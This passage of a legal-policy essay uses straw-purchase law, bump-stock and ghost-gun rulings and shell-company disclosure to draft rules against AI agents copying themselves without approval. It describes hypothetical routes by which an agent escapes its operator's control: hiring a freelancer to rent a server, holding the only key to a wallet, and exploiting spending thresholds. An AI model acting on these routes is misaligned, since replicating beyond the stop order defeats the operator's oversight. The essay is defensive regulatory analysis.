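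The presumption should probably be reversed for agents. Setting up a company takes some effort, and the law treats the result as a separate person with its own debts. An operator can start another agent in seconds, and that agent has no legal existence. It makes sense to treat agents that share a wallet or a memory as one until the operator shows that they are independent. The operator has the records to show this. The host may have only an account name and a payment method, and would need identity checks to learn who controls the account.

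A legislature could avoid the question by limiting each operator's total spending instead. That limit would be simple to apply but would have to vary with the size of the business. A company running 500 unrelated agents for customers at $24 a day each would spend $12,000 a day, though no agent would come close to $1,000. GAO's report on currency reports recommended simpler and clearer aggregation rules, which suggests banks find the existing ones hard to apply even after decades of practice.

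### Rule R and thresholds

Rule R has no threshold, so an agent that wants ten copies can't avoid the rule by making them separately. The first unapproved copy breaks it. If Clerk sets up a copy in several steps over several days, a court can treat the steps as one act, as tax courts do. Rule R as written therefore needs neither an aggregation rule nor a structuring offence.

A ban on unapproved replication would need an aggregation rule as soon as it included a numerical threshold. Operators would press legislators to add a threshold, since they don't want to approve every backup and every extra instance in a busy week. Suppose the law let each agent start one copy a day without approval. One agent would become two on the first day, four on the second and 1,024 by the tenth, though no agent would have exceeded its allowance. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the original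 and all its descendants as a group, so that the group could add only one copy a day and would number 11 after ten days.

An exemption that describes the permitted copies would be safer than one that limits their number. It could use the stop test and cover any copy that the operator's ordinary stop order would reach. An operator would then gain nothing by splitting those copies into smaller batches. Such an exemption is harder to check than a numerical limit, because someone has to test whether the order works. Any cap on the total should apply to everything that one operator runs.

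## Straw purchases: acting through another person

Rule R bars agents, but not people, from starting unapproved copies, so an agent could hire a person to start one. American firearms law had to close a similar gap. Someone who can't lawfully buy a gun, or who doesn't want the police to trace it, can send a friend with a clean record to buy it as a straw purchaser.

### The dealer's check

The Gun Control Act of 1968 bars felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and several other groups from possessing guns, and it relies on licensed dealers to keep guns away from them. A dealer must normally meet the buyer in person, check a photo ID, record the buyer's name, age and address, and run the name through a national background check system. The dealer keeps the paperwork, so police who find a gun at a crime scene can trace it to whoever bought it.

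None of this works if the dealer checks the wrong person, so buyers must complete Form 4473 from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which includes a question on whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer". The version at issue in the leading court case carried a warning in bold type that people acquiring a gun on someone else's behalf are not the actual buyer. In an example from its instructions, Mr Smith gives Mr Jones the money to buy a gun for Mr Smith. Mr Jones must answer "no", and the dealer cannot hand over the gun.

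A false "yes" can break two provisions of title 18 of the U.S. Code:

- **Section 922(a)(6)** makes it a crime to deceive a dealer knowingly about a fact "material to the lawfulness of the sale". The maximum sentence is ten years.
- **Section 924(a)(1)(A)** makes it a crime to lie knowingly about information that the law requires the dealer to keep on record, whether or not it is material. The maximum is five years.

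Both provisions punish the lie and not the purchase. A customer who truthfully answers "no" has broken neither, and simply leaves without the gun.

### Abramski v. United States

Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock 19 handgun for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Abramski v. United States* (2014) recounts that Alvarez sent him a $400 cheque with "Glock 19 handgun" written on it. Abramski went to a licensed dealer, stated on the form that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and bought the gun. He then transferred it to Alvarez, who gave him a receipt. Federal agents found the receipt when they searched Abramski's home over a different crime, and he was sentenced to five years' probation.

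Alvarez could legally own a gun, so the family gained at most the discount from the lie. Abramski argued that only the person at the counter matters under the Act, so his answer was immaterial whoever the gun was for. He argued in the alternative that it was immaterial at least when the true buyer could have passed the check himself. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four.

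The Act refers to the "person" to whom a dealer sells a gun. Justice Kagan, for the majority, took this to mean the person who is paying for the gun and will own it. Otherwise any felon could avoid the background check by hiring someone to buy the gun, and the dealer's records would lead the police to an intermediary who might know almost nothing about the real buyer. In one earlier case, the straw purchaser knew his customer only as "El Mano". Kagan cited Gregory v. Helvering, the 1935 tax case, as an example of courts looking past a nominal party to the real one.

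On Alvarez's eligibility, Kagan compared Abramski to a lawful buyer who gives a false name, which nobody would excuse just because the buyer would also have passed the check under the real one. The Act has the dealer, who can use the background check system, decide who is eligible, rather than a straw purchaser, who can't. Eligible buyers may also have reasons to stay off the record, as did one who used straw purchasers to build up an arsenal for an attack on the federal government.

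Justice Scalia replied for the dissenters that if he gives his son $10 to buy milk and eggs, the shop sells them to his son, not to him. The Act would still be useful on this reading, because the dealer would check and record whoever took the gun away. Congress might have stopped there because the rule was easy to apply, or because a stricter one would not have passed. For roughly 25 years after 1968, ATF itself thought it was lawful to buy a gun for another eligible person. Scalia argued that this made the law at best unclear, so the rule of lenity should have protected Abramski.

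Scalia's grocery example is hard to rebut as an argument about ordinary English, but Kagan's reading makes better sense of the Act as a whole. Congress is unlikely to have required buyers to appear in person if they could send someone else. The decision also shows that American judges sometimes put substance over form in criminal cases, although they did not in McBoyle and Cargill. A legislature can avoid the dispute by stating whose purchase it is when one person buys for another or, in a ban on AI replication, whose copy it is.

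The justices also disagreed about the form. Scalia objected that neither the Act nor any regulation told dealers to record whether a customer was buying for an eligible third party. If a false answer was a crime merely because the question appeared on an official form, he wrote, officials could make it a crime to lie about one's favourite colour. The majority replied that the buyer's identity is fundamental to the sale. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that officials could create crimes by adding questions to a form. A law on hosting AI agents could avoid this dispute by putting the essential question in the statute.

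### Gifts

Someone who buys a gun as a genuine gift counts as the actual buyer. If Abramski had spent his own $400 on the Glock and then given it to his uncle as a present, his answer that he was the actual buyer would have been true, even though the gun would still have reached his uncle after the same background check.

The law treats the two cases differently because Alvarez had agreed to the purchase and paid for it, so he was dealing with the shop through his nephew. The recipient of a gift has no such deal with the shop. The U.S. Supreme Court majority explained that Congress had regulated sales by dealers closely and left later transfers between private people largely alone, probably in part to keep the law simple. Scalia thought this proved his argument, since the government accepted that people could also buy guns to resell or raffle, and nobody would run a background check on the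 raffle winner.

The exception for gifts does not cover giving a gun to a felon or anyone else in a group barred from having one. Under the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly sells or gives a gun to someone in such a group faces up to 15 years in prison. The same section forbids the recipient to possess the gun.

### The 2022 offence

Until 2022 the Gun Control Act had no offence aimed specifically at straw purchasing, as ATF's *Introduction and Methodology*, part of its national study of gun trafficking, explains. Prosecutors mostly had to rely on the lie. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act then added section 932, the U.S. Code's *Straw purchasing of firearms* (2023). It forbids anyone to buy a gun for another person, or at that person's request, "knowing or having reasonable cause to believe" that the other person:

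- belongs to a group that may not have guns,
- intends to use or dispose of the gun in furtherance of a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking, or
- intends to pass it on to someone in either position.

The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the buyer knew or had reasonable cause to believe that someone would use the gun in such a crime.

"Reasonable cause to believe" matters because many straw purchasers don't know the history of the person they are buying for and would rather not ask. Suppose a stranger offers a student $200 to buy six pistols and insists on waiting round the corner. The student has no proof that the stranger is a felon, but a jury could easily find that the student had reasonable cause to believe something of the kind.

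Section 932 is also narrower than the older offences in one respect, because it would not cover Abramski's purchase for his uncle, an eligible buyer with no known criminal plan. The false-statement offences still apply in such a case to protect the dealer's records, while section 932 reserves the heaviest sentences for those who supply guns to dangerous people.

### Evidence from investigations and prosecutions

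ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* is the best source on how common straw purchasing is in gun trafficking. In 2023 the bureau surveyed the lead agent on each potential trafficking case opened between 2017 and 2021 and since closed, and received answers for almost all of the cases. It removed unsuitable cases, which left 9,708 investigations. Agents could identify how the guns had reached the illegal market in 8,373 of them. Straw purchasers were involved in 3,305 (39.5%) of those 8,373 cases and unlicensed private dealers in 40.7%, though a case could count in both groups.

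Straw purchasing has persisted. A 2000 ATF report found it in almost half of trafficking investigations. In a newer study, its share rose from 38.1% of the cases opened in 2017 to 42.6% of those opened in 2021. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them is inexact. The rise from 2017 to 2021 is also uncertain because the newer study left out open cases, which made up nearly half of those begun in 2021. Both studies cover only what ATF investigated, which may differ from how criminals usually get guns. Still, the figures don't suggest that decades of prosecuting people for lying on Form 4473 had eliminated straw purchasing.

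Straw purchasers tend to operate on a small scale. Their cases involved about 11 guns on average, compared with 57 in cases against licensed dealers, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*. But agents linked guns to shootings in 24% of the straw-purchase cases for which they had information, compared with 15% of all cases.

Dealers' records can help catch straw purchasers, but an arrest may not recover the guns they have already handed over. In 2017 an agent in Atlanta noticed that police had recovered two pistols, one in Georgia and one at a gang shooting in Los Angeles, within 30 days of the same man buying them from the same shop. The shop agreed to tell ATF when he came back, and agents followed him home after he bought eight more handguns. He admitted buying 50 to 75 others, mainly for gang members in California who paid money into his bank account.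 He went to prison for almost four years, but the guns he had supplied kept appearing at California crime scenes for years afterwards.

The study covers cases opened before section 932 existed, so it cannot show whether the new offence deters anyone. But prosecutors have used it. Of 207 defendants prosecuted under the 2022 Act in roughly its first 16 months, 80 faced the straw-purchase charge, according to NCJA's *Feds Charge 250 People Under New Law on Gun Trafficking*, which summarises a Washington Post report. The Justice Department later said it had charged more than 500 defendants under the Act's straw-purchase and trafficking offences combined within two years of the Act's signing, according to Scripps News' *President Biden to highlight new milestone in illegal firearm prosecutions*. During the Biden administration, the department regularly sent figures to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand,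 whose bill was the basis for the trafficking offence, according to Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) complained that its requests had gone unanswered since President Trump returned to office.

If the early proportion held, about 190 of the first 500 defendants faced the straw-purchase charge under section 932, or roughly 100 a year. ATF's study covers about 660 straw-purchase investigations a year. The periods differ, and one investigation can produce several defendants, but the comparison suggests that section 932 has added to the older charges without replacing them.

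Research on dealers is more encouraging. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply of new guns to criminals* (2006), by Daniel Webster and colleagues, examined Chicago, Detroit and Gary, where undercover officers had posed as obvious straw purchasers and the cities had then sued the dealers who sold to them. The flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by about 46% in Chicago, with no matching fall in comparison cities. It declined gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary. Because the stings came with lawsuits and heavy publicity, the study cannot show which of these changed the dealers' behaviour.

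ATF's figures are consistent with an effect on dealers. Corrupt dealers featured in almost 9% of the trafficking investigations in its 2000 report, but less than 2% of those in the newer study. The bureau suggests better screening of licence applicants, tighter regulation, deterrence and better business practices as possible reasons, but its data cannot separate their effects. Some dealers still take the risk. In 2018 an informant told a dealer in El Paso that he would fail a background check, and the dealer suggested bringing someone else to fill in the form. The informant returned with an undercover agent, who filled in the form while the informant paid. The dealer was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

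Dealers are easier to influence than straw purchasers because there are fewer of them, they make many sales, and they can lose their licences. Companies that host AI agents are in a similar position, which is a reason to start with them.

### Renting a server for an agent

Suppose that Clerk, the shop's agent, tries to put a copy of itself on a server outside the shop's control. It finds a freelancer online and pays her $50 to follow a list of instructions for opening an account, renting the server in her own name and starting the program. The hosting company sees an ordinary customer with a real name and a valid bank card. This is already partly practical, because agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world through RentAHuman, a platform that Qu and colleagues cite.

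A law modelled on Form 4473 would require the host to ask each customer whether they are acting on an AI agent's instructions and, if so, which person has approved the deployment. A knowingly false answer would be an offence. As in Abramski, it would be no defence that the shop's owner would have approved the copy if asked. The host would have recorded the server as the freelancer's, so an order to stop Clerk and all its copies would leave it running.

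ControlAI's May draft of the British superintelligence bill contains part of this system. Clause 12 would make designated suppliers of computing keep a register of whom they supply, how much, and for what purpose, "so far as is known to the provider". It would not make them ask whether the customer is acting for someone or something else. The register would therefore name the freelancer, and a court might have to decide whether she was really the recipient, much as the US Supreme Court did with Abramski. The draft makes it an offence to give false information under clause 12 to conceal relevant facts. But the duties in that clause fall on suppliers, so it is unclear whether a customer who lied to a supplier would commit the offence.

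A second rule, modelled on section 932, would punish the help itself:

Under **Rule S**, no person may provide computing, an account or labour to an agent at its request if the person knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the agent will use it to do something that requires approval under Rule R or Rule F without that approval.

Under Rule S, another invented example, the freelancer's guilt would depend on what she knew and what the instructions looked like. A request to rent a server for a shop's website should not raise suspicion, but a request to copy several gigabytes of an agent's memory and keys to a new server without telling the shop would give her reasonable cause to believe that the shop had not approved it.

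As with Alvarez's cheque, the source of the money is useful evidence. If Clerk's wallet repays the freelancer for the server, she is probably renting it on Clerk's behalf. But gifts need different treatment. An enthusiast might pay an agent's hosting bill with his own money to see what the agent does. Firearms law can tolerate gifts partly because the recipient must still obey the law on possession. An agent has no legal duties, so the same exception for agents would leave nobody responsible for the server. The enthusiast should have to register with the host as the agent's operator and receive any order to stop it.

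### "Nominal or perfunctory"

The same ControlAI draft has a more ambitious way of dealing with human intermediaries. It restricts certain precursor skills, such as acquiring financial resources, when an AI system can exercise them "independently". Under clause 5(4), a system has a capability independently if it can exercise it while any person's involvement is one of the following:

- "nominal or perfunctory",
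- limited to providing resources, access or execution at the system's direction, or
- otherwise too slight to amount to meaningful human control over the material steps.

Without this clause, a developer could require a person to click "confirm" before every payment and argue that the system never acts independently. Applying the clause to three kinds of person shows how well it works.

If an employee approves all of an agent's requests without reading them, her involvement is perfunctory, and the clause correctly treats the agent as acting independently. Proving that she didn't read them may take some care. If she approved 400 requests in a day at two seconds each, she can't have read them. Her approval rate alone wouldn't prove it, because a reviewer who read 400 good requests would also approve them all. An inspector could test either reviewer by planting a few requests that any attentive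 person would refuse, much as undercover officers test gun dealers.

The freelancer who follows Clerk's instructions may not know that her client is an agent. The clause covers her case either way, because she is providing access and execution at the system's direction. This is sensible, since fooling her doesn't make the system less capable. A harder case is a contractor whom the agent asks for "reliable hosting" and who then chooses the provider, designs the set-up and decides how to secure it. His work is more than mere execution, and he controls some material steps without knowing what they are for. A developer could argue that the system depended on his judgement. The better view is that meaningful control requires knowing what one is controlling, but the draft doesn't state this requirement.

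Suppose an owner reads each of her agent's requests and refuses about one in twenty. The clause probably doesn't treat the agent as dependent on her, even though she plainly exercises control. The test is whether the system "is capable of" exercising the skill with only nominal human involvement, and an agent that works well under a careful owner might work just as well under a careless one. Her refusals would help the developer only if they showed that the agent regularly fails without her corrections.

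That result is right for a law about capabilities, because a developer shouldn't be able to get a dangerous system classed as harmless by selling it to careful people. It would be wrong for Rule R, which is meant to secure the owner's approval. A ban on acts could borrow the wording of clause 5(4) but apply it to each copy separately. An approval would not count if the person's involvement in making that copy was nominal or limited to carrying out the agent's instructions. The owner's approval would then be valid, the employee's would not, and the freelancer's obedience would not count as approval. People would not have to refuse a set number of requests to prove that they were paying attention.

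### No one to prosecute behind the straw

The firearms model has a serious limitation when the customer is an AI agent. The state can imprison a barred person for having a gun, and the straw purchaser can give evidence against that person in return for a lighter sentence. The man in Atlanta agreed to help investigators after they interviewed him. An agent cannot stand trial, and punishing it would mean little even if it could, so the offence has to apply to the intermediary or the operator.

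Copying existing wording would therefore leave a gap. Section 932 applies to a purchase for "any other person", and an agent is not a person. Clause 22 of ControlAI's draft would treat an individual as guilty for taking part in an offence committed by "another person", and an agent is not a person under the draft either. If an agent arranged everything itself and no developer or operator had committed an offence, someone who knowingly helped the agent would not be taking part in another person's offence. Rule S avoids this problem by making the help itself an offence.

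Where someone else has committed an offence, clause 22 errs in the other direction. An individual who contributed to it is liable unless they show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were taking part, and took all reasonable steps to avoid doing so. The freelancer could meet the first two conditions and fail the third because she never asked who her client was. That is a lot to demand of someone doing a $50 job, especially as offences under Part 2 of the draft carry up to life imprisonment. Section 932 is fairer because the prosecution has to show reasonable cause. Online marketplaces could make reasonable cause easier to judge by telling workers when a client is an AI agent. The label alone would not make a job suspicious, but it would stop workers from assuming that a person had thought the request through.

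If the freelancer is innocent, the next question is whether the operator, the shop's owner, is guilty. Under the criminal-law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is guilty of it. That doctrine doesn't fit the owner, because Clerk used the freelancer, perhaps against her wishes. A rule that made her guilty of whatever Clerk arranged would punish an unlucky owner as severely as one who intended the crime.

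Qu and colleagues suggest a more limited approach, in which people who materially enable an agent's deployment or benefit from it would keep some liability for what it does, especially if they left out legally required safeguards. For Rule R, these safeguards could include a block on hiring people or renting servers without approval, and a log of every attempt. An operator who had both safeguards but whose agent still got round them would have to help stop the copy but would face no penalty. An operator who had neither would pay a civil fine, and only operators who knew what the agent was doing and let it continue could go to prison. A developer who has given up control of an agent but still collects part of its income would also be liable, as someone who benefits from it.

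The authorities could also freeze or seize the agent's funds. This works if the money is in a bank or with a company that obeys court orders. It is much harder if the agent holds the only key to a cryptographic wallet, which nobody can disable at the network level.

Some agents may keep running after their operators die, disappear or release them anonymously as an experiment. If such an agent hires an innocent freelancer, there may be nobody to punish. The freelancer's account is then the authorities' most useful evidence, because it leads them to a host that can switch off the agent's server.

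## Convertible parts and close substitutes

Rule S, the invented ban on helping an agent make an unapproved copy, could apply to a freelancer who rents the server but would not apply to a company that sells an agent needing only one more piece before it can copy itself. Comparable products in American gun law include kits that buyers finish at home and accessories that make a legal rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Within ten months, the Supreme Court ruled that a regulator could not treat one such accessory as a machine gun but could treat at least some kits as guns.

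### Bump stocks

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that "automatically" fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading. A semiautomatic rifle reloads itself but fires only once each time the shooter engages the trigger, so it falls outside the definition.

A bump stock replaces a semiautomatic rifle's stock, the part that rests against the shoulder, with a casing that lets the rest of the gun slide. After each shot, the recoil pushes the gun back and the trigger resets. The hand that isn't on the trigger keeps pushing the gun forward, so the trigger bumps against the shooter's stationary finger and the gun fires again. An ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute with a semiautomatic rifle, and a professional up to 180. With a bump stock the rate is 400 to 800, overlapping the 700 to 950 of the army's M16.

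ATF decided on more than ten occasions that bump stocks did not turn rifles into machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman using them killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas. Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to ban devices that speed up semiautomatic rifles, but none became law. In 2018, ATF reinterpreted the 1934 definition of a machine gun to include bump stocks and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued to challenge the new interpretation.

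Cargill won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Garland v. Cargill*, 2024). Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the trigger has to reset between shots, so every shot needs its own "function of the trigger", and a bump stock only shortens the time between shots. He added that even if a single function of the trigger fired several shots, the rifle would not be firing "automatically", because the shooter must keep pushing it forward with the right amount of force. The government objected that this reading made the law easy to evade. Thomas answered that the law still covered every traditional machine gun, and that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but had not.

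Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that "function of the trigger" refers to what the shooter does, not to what happens inside the gun. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, treated it as equivalent to a single pull of the trigger. A shooter with a bump stock starts the firing once and then maintains pressure, much as a shooter with an M16 does.

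Sotomayor's historical evidence is good, but the majority had a strong reply. A skilled shooter can produce the same effect as a bump stock with an unmodified rifle by hooking a finger through a belt loop, and everyone agreed that an unmodified rifle is not a machine gun. She distinguished the bump stock because it automates what the skilled shooter must do by hand.

Justice Alito, who joined the majority, thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he considered the text clear, and said Congress might already have amended it if ATF had kept to its earlier view. A regulator that stretches an old definition can therefore make a new law less likely, and if a court rejects its reading, it is left without a rule that covers the device.

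### Gun kits

The Gun Control Act of 1968 has a broader definition, which covers any weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. It also covers the "frame or receiver", the part that houses the firing mechanism. Companies began selling kits with an unfinished frame, and some argued that these were not firearms and so needed no serial numbers or background checks. Police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that extended the Act's requirements to kits and partly finished frames that buyers could readily complete.

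In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a pistol. He reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured thing before it is finished, provided its purpose is obvious. For example, people call a table from IKEA a table while it is still in the box. The Act lists starter guns as weapons, although they fire blanks until someone alters them.

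Gorsuch accepted that this reasoning has limits. A few lines of writing are not a novel, and at some point a kit is too incomplete to be a weapon, but he did not say where that point is. The challengers had contested the whole rule before ATF could enforce it, so the government only had to show that the Act covered some kits. Howe explains in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the justices left room for challenges over particular products.

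Thomas, now in dissent, pointed out that Congress wrote "readily be converted" into the clause on weapons but not into the clause on frames. ATF had made the same argument in a court filing in 2021. Alito's dissent was about procedure. He agreed that the rule was valid for a kit as nearly finished as Polymer80's, but doubted that this was enough to uphold the whole rule.

Sotomayor had warned that the reasoning in Cargill would raise doubts about forced-reset triggers, which push the trigger forward again after each shot. In July 2024, a federal judge in Texas relied on Cargill to hold that these triggers are not machine guns. In May 2025, the Justice Department settled with a leading maker, Rare Breed Triggers, and let it resume sales in return for a promise not to design the triggers for pistols. VanDerStok, by contrast, left ATF's rule on kits in place. More than a dozen states ban bump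 stocks under their own laws, and a similar number regulate ghost guns.

### Mechanism, result or remaining work

A legislature can define a forbidden product by how it works, what it achieves, or how easily it can be converted into something forbidden.

| Definition | Example | What it misses | What it wrongly covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | "A single function of the trigger" | Bump stocks | A gun that fires two slow shots for each pull |
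| Result | An imagined limit of 400 rounds a minute | A device that fires 390 | Ordinary rifles, if an expert with a belt loop can reach 400 |
| Remaining work | "May readily be converted" | A kit made slightly harder to finish | Ordinary products that happen to be easy to alter |

A clause that covers unfinished or convertible weapons only helps a regulator if the finished weapon meets the underlying definition. The word "readily" in the 1968 Act therefore doesn't explain by itself why ATF won the second case. The machine-gun definition has similar wording, and includes weapons that "can be readily restored" to automatic fire and parts "designed and intended" to convert a gun into a machine gun. Those words didn't help ATF in the bump-stock case, because a rifle with a bump stock fully installed still did not meet the definition. The 1968 Act defines a firearm by a result, firing a projectile,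 and a finished kit plainly achieves that result.

Rule R forbids an agent from starting a copy of itself without a person's approval. It does not forbid selling an agent that can almost copy itself, so a legislature that wanted to stop such sales would need a separate rule about products. Suppose a supplier sells the shop its agent, Clerk, with every component it needs to copy itself except one.

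A ban on agents that "transfer their own model to another machine" defines the product by mechanism. It would miss Clerk if Clerk uses a model that another company hosts, even after the missing piece arrives, and it would cover a harmless agent that moves its model to a new machine during routine maintenance. A ban on agents that "can start a copy beyond the reach of the operator's stop order" defines the product by result and avoids both mistakes. But Clerk can't do this on the day of the sale, so the supplier could argue that the ban does not yet apply. Adding "or can readily be modified to do so" would cover the sale, as long as the missing piece is easy to supply.

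Whether leaving out a piece makes an agent system unfinished depends on the piece. A supplier who leaves out a script has left out very little, because an agent that writes software may be able to write the script itself. Leaving out the password for a rented server doesn't make the system unfinished either, because every buyer enters one during set-up, just as a pistol sold without ammunition is still considered a finished pistol.

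However, the missing credential could also be a code that a person must enter for each new copy, after seeing where the copy would run. Entering the code takes seconds, so the product would fail a test that counted only time. Yet the code is the approval that Rule R requires, and the legislature should want suppliers to build agents that cannot copy themselves without it. The test should therefore measure how easily the agent could make a copy without the approval, for instance by bypassing the code.

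### Measuring ease

ATF's 2022 rule uses several factors to decide whether someone can "readily" complete a gun, including time, ease, expertise, equipment and the availability of other parts, but sets no maximum time. ATF had tested the "Buy Build Shoot" kit by giving it to a person who had never seen it. That person built a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools and instructions from YouTube.

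The U.S. Supreme Court used the Act's own example, the starter gun, to decide whether the kit's 21-minute assembly time was short enough. Someone without specialised knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour, and Congress had treated starter guns as convertible. The kit took no more time, skill or equipment, so it qualified too. The example gave the judges a benchmark that the word "readily" alone would not have provided.

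A regulator could test an agent in much the same way, by timing how long a newcomer takes to get an unapproved copy running on an isolated machine. Four things would need settling in advance:

- **Time:** a limit of one hour would follow the starter-gun comparison, but the hours a computer spends working unattended should probably count for less than a person's.
- **Skill:** the newcomer could ask another AI system to do the difficult parts. If the test forbids this, it will understate how easy the conversion is for real buyers.
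- **Cost:** a change that takes 20 minutes of a person's attention might need $100,000 of computing. That is easy for a large company and impossible for most hobbyists.
- **Access:** anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can train it further. A customer who only sends requests to a hosted model usually cannot, so the same model may be easy for its developer to modify and very hard for everyone else.

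The answers will also change over time. In 1968 the machinery for making a gun at home was too expensive for most people, and newer plastics and 3D printing changed that without any change in the law. The same shift could happen with agents in months. An agent that took an expert a week to convert in January might take a novice an afternoon by December, even if its supplier had changed nothing. The fairest rule would judge each sale by what was possible on that date and require suppliers to repeat the test for as long as they keep selling.

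### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

In their summary of the Sanders–Casar bill on superintelligence, the sponsors define superintelligence to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. This wording prevents a company from evading the bill by removing one component from a finished superintelligent system and claiming to have built something else.

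The summary does not define "easily", and it gives no example comparable to the starter gun. A court could borrow ATF's factors, but convertibility would be harder to prove than in the gun cases. ATF could convert a kit and fire the pistol, whereas proving in the same way that a system can easily become superintelligent would mean building what the bill bans. Without such a demonstration, prosecutors would have to rely on experts' predictions, which is uncomfortable in a bill with prison terms of up to 20 years.

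The summary's definition also covers systems with sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but this branch omits the words about easy modification. A defendant could repeat Thomas's argument about frames and say that Congress knew how to cover modifiable systems but chose not to in this branch. That argument failed in 2025 partly because a word like "frame" can describe an unfinished object. "Sufficient capabilities" is harder to read that way, since a system that needs more work does not yet have them. The sponsors could settle the question by applying the easy-modification wording to both branches or explaining why it belongs to only one.

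The wording already appears in Senator Hawley's testing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's definition covers AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics: long autonomous operation, human-level ability in most domains, and a potential capacity to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The bill does not define "easily" either, but this does little harm because it uses the definition only to direct research and advice to Congress, and the worst consequence is a study of the wrong system. Its fines are for developers who deploy advanced systems without taking part in the testing programme or who withhold information from it.

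### Ordinary products that are easy to convert

The main objection to any such clause is that it would cover almost every capable agent. An agent that can write code, use a command line and open accounts already has most of what it needs to copy itself, and may lack only a single instruction. Judge Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had struck down ATF's rule on kits, raised the same concern about the AR-15, a very popular semiautomatic rifle. He wrote that owners can convert any AR-15 into a machine gun with cheap pieces of metal, even coat hangers. He warned that millions of Americans are "felons-in-waiting" if an object counts as whatever someone can readily turn it into.

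Gorsuch replied that the machine-gun law is a separate statute with different wording, and that the government had said it does not regard AR-15 receivers as machine-gun parts. His reply protects owners for now, but he did not dispute Oldham's point about how easy the conversion is. A new law on AI agents would have no long history of narrower interpretation, so its drafters would have to write the limit into the text.

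A ban could apply only to agents with components that someone built for the prohibited purpose. The machine-gun law covers a single conversion part only if someone designed and intended it "solely and exclusively" for conversion. An auto sear, a small part that keeps a rifle firing while the shooter holds the trigger, meets that test, but a coat hanger that does the same job does not. By the same reasoning, the ban would not cover a general agent with an ordinary backup tool, but it would cover one with a module for starting copies that the operator's stop order cannot reach.

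Marketing can help show the purpose. Gorsuch thought the name "Buy Build Shoot" made it plain, and one seller advertised bump stocks as "the closest you can get to full auto". ATF's rule goes further by letting the agency consider tools, instructions and marketing materials when it decides whether an unfinished frame is a firearm. Thomas objected with photographs of two unfinished receivers, which differed only in that one came with drill bits and a jig, a guide for drilling in the right place. He found it absurd that adding these tools could turn the same piece of metal into a gun. The majority left the question for a later case.

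Thomas is right that the metal is the same, but a seller who includes the jig has removed much of the buyer's work and made the product's purpose plain. A slogan is weaker evidence, because it does not reduce that work and sellers will drop it once a ban takes effect. Marketing should therefore support a case against a supplier but not be enough to prove one.

These limits could produce a workable rule, which is again an invention:

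Under **Rule C**, no one may supply an agent along with a component designed to let it start copies of itself without a person's approval, if a typical buyer could make the two work together within an hour.

The supplier who left out only the script or the server password would break Rule C, provided the other components were designed for unapproved copying. The supplier whose agent needs a fresh code for every copy would not break it unless a typical buyer could easily disable the check. The maker of a general coding agent would not break it either, even if a determined customer could get the agent to copy itself. A cautious legislature might dislike this last gap, but closing it would mean banning useful agents for what a customer might do with them. Rule R would still apply if the agent made an unapproved copy.

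Suppliers could try to avoid Rule C by having one company sell the agent and another sell the copying module. The rule should therefore cover any separately sold module that has no substantial use except unapproved copying. Modules that also have a lawful use are harder to classify. In United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co. (1992), a manufacturer sold a pistol with a kit that could turn it into either a lawful long rifle or a restricted short one. The Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and ruled for the manufacturer under the rule of lenity. A module that restores crashed agents but can also start unapproved copies would raise the same doubt.

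Borderline products also call for mild penalties. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in VanDerStok, wrote separately that the line between covered and uncovered kits is "not entirely clear". He was reassured that the government must prove wilfulness to punish licensing, record-keeping and serial-number offences, though it need not do so for background-check offences. Justice Sotomayor thought manufacturers had less reason to worry, because they can send ATF a product and ask for its classification. An AI regulator could offer suppliers the same service, and the timed test would give it a definite result to report.

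## Nominees, shell companies and disclosure of who is in control

A regulator who wants to stop an agent, or to fine someone for releasing it, first has to find a person, and a company can make that person hard to find. In an earlier example, a small company rented servers while its only director signed whatever an agent drafted. Governments have tried for decades to identify the people behind shell companies, and their experience is a fair guide to how well a similar law would work for agents.

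### Nominees and beneficial owners

A nominee shareholder appears on a company's list of shareholders but holds the shares for someone else, who takes the dividends and decides how to vote. A nominee director sits on the board and follows another person's instructions. Both arrangements are legal in most countries and often harmless. Stockbrokers, for example, commonly hold their clients' shares through a nominee company because it makes trading cheaper. Nominees become a problem when they front for a shell company, which has no real business but can still own property and open a bank account. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, quote a firm that sold shell companies and suggested using one as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy".

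Disclosure laws look past nominees to the beneficial owner, and they generally use two tests:

- **Ownership share:** the person holds more than a set fraction of the shares or votes, usually 25%, directly or through others.
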